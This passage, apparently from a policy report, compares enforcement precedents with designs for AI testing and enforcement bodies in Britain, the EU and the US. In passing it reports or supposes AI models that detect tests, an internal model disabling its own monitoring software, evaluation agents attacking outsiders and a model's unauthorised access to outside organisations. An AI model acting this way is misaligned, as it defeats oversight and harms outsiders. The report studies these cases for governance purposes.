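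| Enforcer's own technical work | OSHA can take its own samples | OSHA inspects for dust | CMS inspectors | Two government laboratories |
| Clear legal limit | For some substances | No dust standard for general industry | Laboratory rules | 0.07 grams per mile |
| Outcome | Many voluntary changes | No standard after 19 years | Certificate revoked | Billions of dollars in penalties |

The contrast between the four cases is informative, but so few cases cannot prove what causes an agency to act. The Theranos and Volkswagen cases are also famous because they succeeded, and similar complaints that failed would be harder to find.

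A right of entry lets testers find out what is wrong, but it does not make anyone act. NIOSH and the Chemical Safety Board both have this right, and neither can be sure that OSHA will act on its findings. The right matters most when the evidence is inside a company, as it was at Theranos and as unreleased models and test logs are at an AI company.

Deadlines worked best when they applied to the company and it would lose something by missing them. Theranos risked losing its certificate if it could not answer CMS, and Volkswagen could not sell its new diesels until it explained itself. OSHA lost nothing by delaying the dust rule. A deadline for an enforcement agency to answer an AI testing body would probably produce letters and perhaps a useful public record, but penalties would depend on the agency's powers and its willingness to use them.

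The Californian regulator's laboratory had passed the Volkswagens before the university tested them on the road, so having its own laboratory does not guarantee that an enforcer will catch cheating. The laboratory helped most after the university's warning, when its engineers could check the company's excuses and proposed repair without outside help. An attorney general has no such staff to check a developer's claim that it has fixed a dangerous model.

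The clear legal limit seems to have mattered most. The New York official needed only a rule about handling samples to recognise the conduct as a violation, and the road test results only had to be compared with a number. OSHA agreed with the Chemical Safety Board about dust but had not written a standard it could enforce. Companies in both successful cases also needed the government's permission to operate or sell, so regulators could put pressure on them before proving anything in court. AI developers in the United States do not need such permission.

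### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Testers have few agreed limits to hold an AI model to. A car's emissions have a unit, and laboratories that measure them correctly should get nearly the same figure. But nobody has settled how much help with a pathogen is too much for a model to give, or how to measure that help so that different testers get similar results. Theranos argued that its technology was too new to have peers to compare results with. That was a poor excuse, because a reliable machine could check the same blood sample, but an AI developer could make the argument more plausibly.

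The closest substitute for a legal limit, such as the emission limit Volkswagen had to meet, is the threshold in a developer's own safety framework. California's Attorney General could compare a test result with that threshold, but the developer, unlike Volkswagen, can rewrite the standard it is held to.

An AI model can also be harder to retest than a car. Volkswagen had sold hundreds of thousands of its cars, and regulators could buy or borrow one whenever they wished. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can alter or withdraw it overnight, and a tester who returns a week later may find that the behaviour has gone. The change is good for public safety if it is a real repair, but it also removes the evidence that the company's earlier assurances were false, unless the company has kept the old version or the testers have good logs. Models with published parameters are an exception,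 because anyone can keep a copy.

Evidence can vanish in older industries too, as it did at Theranos. When a grand jury demanded a working copy of the company's laboratory database, the government received a copy it could not open, and Theranos dismantled the original four days later. Prosecutors still had the inspection report and the witnesses. An agency pursuing an AI company might have no inspection report and no product to examine, so it would depend more on preserving records early.

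The closest parallel between the Volkswagen case and AI is that both the cars and the models can detect a test. Volkswagen's software recognised laboratory conditions and switched on the full emission controls. For AI models, logs from ordinary use may be the nearest equivalent of measuring a car's emissions on the road. But Volkswagen's engineers had written the software, so finding it was strong evidence of fraud, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. Even if testers proved that a model behaved better during tests, an enforcement agency would still need to show what the company knew.

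## Whether one body should both test and enforce

The agencies that punished Theranos and Volkswagen did some of their own technical work. Some proposals would give AI regulators a similar mix of expertise and power, and others would keep the two apart. Governments can choose among three designs:

- Separate bodies, where one office tests models, another enforces the law, and neither owes the other anything. Britain and the United States work this way.
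- One combined body that tests models and also punishes companies. The EU AI Office is the main example.
- Separate bodies with a binding link, where a law obliges testers to pass on certain findings and the enforcement agency to answer them. No country is known to have set up such a link between an AI testing body and an outside agency.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer reports that a model the company uses only internally has learned to switch off the software that monitors it, and that managers have recorded this as a routine fault. Someone has to find out whether the model does this, how dangerous it is, and whether the company broke a law by not reporting it.

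### The argument for keeping them apart

The usual argument for separation runs as follows:

1. Companies give testers more access when the testers cannot punish them.
2. Good testing needs that access.
3. Testers should therefore not enforce the law.

People seem to speak more freely to a body that cannot punish them. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration set up a scheme for pilots and air traffic controllers to report dangerous incidents. A year later it had NASA, which has no power over their licences, collect the reports instead, because it expected people to trust a neutral body more. The comparison with AI is imperfect because pilots decide for themselves what to report, while an AI developer's lawyers and managers decide what a tester sees.

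OpenAI fits the same pattern, since it apparently told METR more by invitation than it told California under subpoena.

Yet testers without enforcement powers have also lacked access to some models. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a 2024 parliamentary report that found the British institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused such testing, since the companies had agreed to it at the Bletchley summit.

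The British institute's loss of access in September 2026, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri put at 17 days, counts more heavily against the argument. Companies may still be wary of punishment, but the institute's lack of power to punish them did not preserve its access once the White House wanted the models withheld.

A legal power to demand models might have helped, because Anthropic could have told Washington that British law required it to comply. But a company can avoid such a law by keeping a model out of the country. A British duty that applied only to models on sale in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had offered only to a set of American organisations.

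Testers can examine a model without the company's help once it is on sale, so an institute that loses early access has to start testing later and can't test the versions without safeguards. Testers need cooperation more when they check insiders' claims about models that customers can't use.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that companies will only ever grant access voluntarily. If a law compels access, the case for separation rests mainly on candour, which no law can compel. Nobody has measured how much candour testers get now or how much they would lose by gaining enforcement powers, so this is the weakest part of the evidence on both sides.

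If testing and enforcement were separate, the engineer's claim about the monitoring software would probably stall at whichever body received it. The British institute could ask for the model, but the company could refuse, and no British regulator has a law that clearly applies. In California, the Attorney General could demand the logs, but the office's lawyers would have to judge without testers whether the logs showed a reportable incident under SB 53. An engineer who went to both a testing body and the Attorney General would have a better chance, though secrecy law could still stop the two from sharing information.

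### The argument for one body

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that studies data and AI, argued in July 2026 that the AI Security Institute had built world-class technical capacity but remained disconnected from regulatory action. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the group sees a gap between identifying AI risks and preventing them. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, points out that the AI Security Institute can advise a developer to reduce a serious risk but cannot act if the developer declines.

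Findings can lead to changes without enforcement power, although some supporters of a combined body say they cannot. Anthropic fixed the two weaknesses that the US centre found, and most respondents to NIOSH's survey reported changes in their workplaces after an evaluation that nobody could enforce. Companies tend to act on advice when the repair is cheap. The supporters' argument is much stronger for expensive repairs, such as delaying a release or taking an internal model out of use, where an insider is most likely to feel ignored.

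A combined body also avoids a hand-over, which takes time and loses detail. A tester's report leaves out most of what the tester noticed, including odd results that did not fit the main finding. If the logs in the engineer's case stopped an hour before the monitoring failed, a tester would spot the gap at once and ask who had stopped them. In a combined body, that tester could draft the next demand for documents the same afternoon. If the bodies were separate, the tester might never see the logs, and the lawyer who did might not notice the gap.

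In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), argued that governments need institutions with deep expertise, and named the AI Security Institute as a modern one. His historical example was the factory inspectorate. Early in the Industrial Revolution, Parliament passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created the inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The inspectors could enter mills, make rules and fine owners. The institute can do none of these things at an AI company, so the example gives more support to a body that both tests and enforces than to the present arrangement.

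The inspectors' later history also supports one of the objections to combining the roles. In 1844 Parliament took away their power to sit as magistrates, so they could still prosecute mill owners but no longer decide the cases.

A combined AI body would face the same complaint, because its staff would design the test, run it, decide what counts as failing and then propose the fine. A company could reasonably ask who had checked their work. The British institute had its own accident in July 2026, when agents in its evaluation attacked outsiders. If the institute had also been the regulator, it would have had to decide how much of the blame belonged to Anthropic, to OpenAI and to itself. An appeal to a court helps, but judges usually review the reasoning behind a test and do not run it again.

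Another danger is that a combined body could be captured by industry, gradually coming to serve the companies it oversees. It would depend on AI companies for staff, technical knowledge and often goodwill, and the companies would have one office to win over instead of two. A separate testing body can publish findings that embarrass a passive enforcement agency, as the Chemical Safety Board did with OSHA over dust, though this achieved little. But separation does not prevent political interference. The White House halted the US centre's reports although the centre had no power to punish anyone.

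Enforcement could also make recruitment harder. A regulator would need stricter rules on its staff's shares, former employers and later jobs. Its scientists would spend part of their time preserving evidence, answering lawyers and giving testimony, which is not why most of them left industry. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treats this as a real risk. It credits the British institute's work to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and argues that the government must protect both.

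### The EU AI Office as a combined body

The EU's AI Act puts testing and enforcement in one body. Makers of general-purpose models have had to meet the Act's requirements since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, gained the power to enforce them a year later. The office can now demand information (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92), order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101).

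Article 92 lets the office evaluate a model to check whether the company is obeying the law when the documents are not enough. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks without first suspecting a breach, which gives it some of the freedom a testing body has to examine dangers that are still legal. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the power as extending to models that companies have not yet released, but lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches before release.

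The office has few technical staff for this range of work. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. The British institute, which has no enforcement work, employs more than 100 technical staff. The Commission has tried to make up the difference with contractors. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with evaluating risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Contractors bring skills quickly, but the best-qualified firms may also work for the developers, and a company contesting a fine will raise any such conflict of interest.

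The office has so far used only the mildest of its powers, formal requests for information. It sent the first ones on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received requests about safety, security and copyright. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, since he is a lawyer in the field and quotes the letters' title, but the office may have sent the requests in stages.

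The Commission's tone hardened after the summer's incidents. On 11 September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that it was high time for AI companies to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office asked the two companies about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

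By early December the Commission had announced no compulsory model evaluation, order or fine under these powers. Nobody yet knows whether the office can run a demanding test on a reluctant company's model, which is the main reason for combining testing and enforcement in one body.

The office was also slow to learn about the Hugging Face attack. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. The attack came before the enforcement powers began, but those powers would not have helped an office that did not know what to ask, and an insider's report could have given it that information.

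The engineer's claim would get furthest in the EU, where one office could receive it, demand the monitoring logs, have its own specialists read them, and order changes if they confirmed a serious risk. The company's best defence would be that the Act does not cover a model it uses only internally. If the office lost that argument, neither its specialists nor its legal powers would help. The office also has 36 people to evaluate models, so it might take up the claim slowly or not at all.

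### Separate bodies with a binding link

A binding link between separate testing and enforcement bodies would be meant to preserve the testers' good relations with companies while ensuring that someone with enforcement power reads their findings. The law would have to require testers to refer certain findings, let them include confidential material, set a deadline for the enforcement agency to respond, and allow the agency to obtain a model or its logs and lend them to the testers.

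The last of these would help insiders most, because it would get past the company refusals that stop a testing body today. The engineer could report to either body. The enforcement agency would demand the logs and order the company to keep a copy of the model, and the testers would examine both and explain their findings. Neither body would have to take on work it lacks the staff or authority to do.

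Companies would be at least as wary of compulsory referrals as of voluntary ones, so the law would have to narrowly define the testers' duty to refer cases. It could require referral only when testers have confirmed a serious danger and the company has failed to deal with it within a set period, such as 30 days. A company that fixed its weaknesses in that time would keep them private. But this rule would do little to address claims that a company had already concealed something, so testers would also need to refer evidence of deliberate concealment immediately.

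The dispute over combustible dust showed that a deadline for the enforcement agency achieves little by itself. The link would be stronger if delay also burdened the company, for example by requiring it to keep a disputed internal model under extra monitoring until the agency reached a decision.

| | Separate bodies | One combined body | Separate bodies with a binding link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the company's logs | The enforcement agency, if it has a legal hook | The same body | The enforcement agency, which shares them with testers |
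| Who interprets them | Lawyers, or experts they hire | Its own testers | The testing body |
| Who can order a change | A court or regulator, if a law fits | The same body | The enforcement agency |
| Main threat to the claim | Nobody has both the evidence and the expertise | Limited staff, industry influence, or a gap in the law | The agency answers but does not act |
| Likely effect on candour | Smallest | Largest | Depends on what testers must refer |

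All three designs can also lead to enforcement only if a law forbids what the engineer describes. Without such a law, a combined body could confirm the claim faster than two separate ones but would have nothing to enforce.

### British proposals and the government's position

Britain once planned to give the institute's work legal force. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from government. Ministers repeatedly delayed the bill and never introduced it.

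The Ada Lovelace Institute's July 2026 proposal goes further than the shelved plan. It calls for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their public release, and intervene when somebody identifies harm. The regulator could employ its own testers or commission tests from the AI Security Institute, so the proposal could lead to either one body that both tests and enforces or a binding link between two bodies.

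*Guardrails for growth*, which the Commons committee published on 18 November, leans towards separating testing from enforcement. The committee stresses that the institute is not a regulator. It wants the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research institutions, to decide what risk is acceptable, which points to a regulator outside the institute. It also warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

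The committee lists ten gaps in British law, and at least five bear directly on the engineer's claim. Britain lacks statutory access to models, sufficient controls on models that companies use before release, compulsory incident reporting, powers to halt a model's use, and adequate protection for whistleblowers. A dedicated regulator with access to models would only partly fill these gaps. The committee also suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, which could work like OSHA's general duty clause.

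The government has been less definite. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan told the Labour Party conference in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that British copyright law and a shortage of energy and data centres already made it impossible to build superintelligence in the country. Lawyers told Breese that Narayan had overstated the legal position, and his argument does not address models that American companies build in the United States and sell in Britain. In his speech on AI security on 12 October, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

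The first real step came the same month in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as energy, health and water. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the government added a clause allowing it to inspect AI companies, test their platforms, and require them to test their own models, with sanctions for those that refuse. The clause could cover a developer anywhere in the world if, for instance, an energy company relied on its model and this made the developer a critical supplier.

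Smith opposes the clause, partly because the government introduced it so late that Parliament had little time to examine it. She also fears that companies will withhold models from Britain, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. The figures support a modest version of her concern. Britain has no general AI law, so most of its delays must have other causes, and the EU's higher figure may reflect its data protection and competition rules as well as the AI Act. Still, even a small rise in delays would matter to a country with no frontier developer of its own.

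The clause would probably move Britain towards a combined system, with ministers using the powers and the institute supplying the testers. The clause suits claims about hacking or failed monitoring better than claims about biological weapons, because the bill covers the security of networks and services. Even for the engineer's claim, the government would have to show that the developer was a critical supplier, and it might have no power over an internal model that no British service used.

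The bill had still not become law on 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced that the government would pass it. Andy Burnham presented the rest of his policy as cooperation. He asked companies to be open about risks, offered them independent evaluations by the institute, and called for an international agreement under which developers report incidents quickly and independent experts can check how they manage risks. The Budget had added £500 million for purposes that include testing frontier models and defending public services from cyberattacks. This would strengthen the institute's expertise, but the announcement contains no plan to give the institute powers of its own or to set up a separate AI regulator.

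### American proposals

The bills that would write the US centre into law and raise its budget would give it no power to punish anyone. Other proposals from 2026 would put enforcement in the same department as the testers or close to them.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September, would create a permanent AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department, according to Mills. Companies could face civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, or about $91 million for a violation lasting a year. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation. If the board drew on the US centre's testers, the two would form a linked pair inside one department. But sharing a department guarantees little, as the June decision to restrict Anthropic's models showed.

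Another bill would require some developers to report certain events to the government. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set capability thresholds for models that could threaten national security or public safety. Developers of such models would then have seven days to report an event once they knew or reasonably believed it had occurred. Reportable events include a model trying to evade human oversight, get around safeguards or resist shutdown. The engineer's claim closely fits that description, and a dated message to managers would help show when the seven days began.

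Some proposals would add new overseers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and several other agencies set common hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as government supervisors do at large banks and nuclear plants. Companies that hid known risks would face penalties. An engineer could speak to an examiner in the same building, and the examiner could look at the logs that day.

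Bank supervision also shows how such examiners can come under pressure. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had assigned to Goldman Sachs, lost her job in 2012 and alleged that her managers had pressed her to soften a critical finding about the bank. The New York Fed denied the allegation, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit before trial.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses a type of regulator that industry and the administration might both accept. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and fines them. An AI version could pay enough to attract good testers, and it would both test models and punish companies. It would also be the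 design most exposed to capture, because the companies would fund it. An engineer who reported a claim to it might have no protection from dismissal, because SB 53 does not clearly cover reports to a private organisation.

One argument against giving the US centre itself more authority is that its other duties include defending American companies against foreign regulation. Congress dealt with a similar conflict in 1974, when it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the regulatory work to a new agency. The centre's parent, NIST, also develops standards for much of American industry. Companies share technical information with NIST partly because it cannot fine them, and giving the centre an enforcement role could damage that trust in industries well beyond AI.

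Political control is a more immediate concern. If the centre could fine companies or block their models, the White House officials who halted its reports could use those powers against a company they disliked or spare one they favoured. An insider's claim about a favoured company might then be dropped, while a weaker claim about a rival was investigated quickly. An independent board with fixed terms and a duty to publish its reasons would reduce that risk, but a White House that removed one of the centre's directors within days could challenge those protections.
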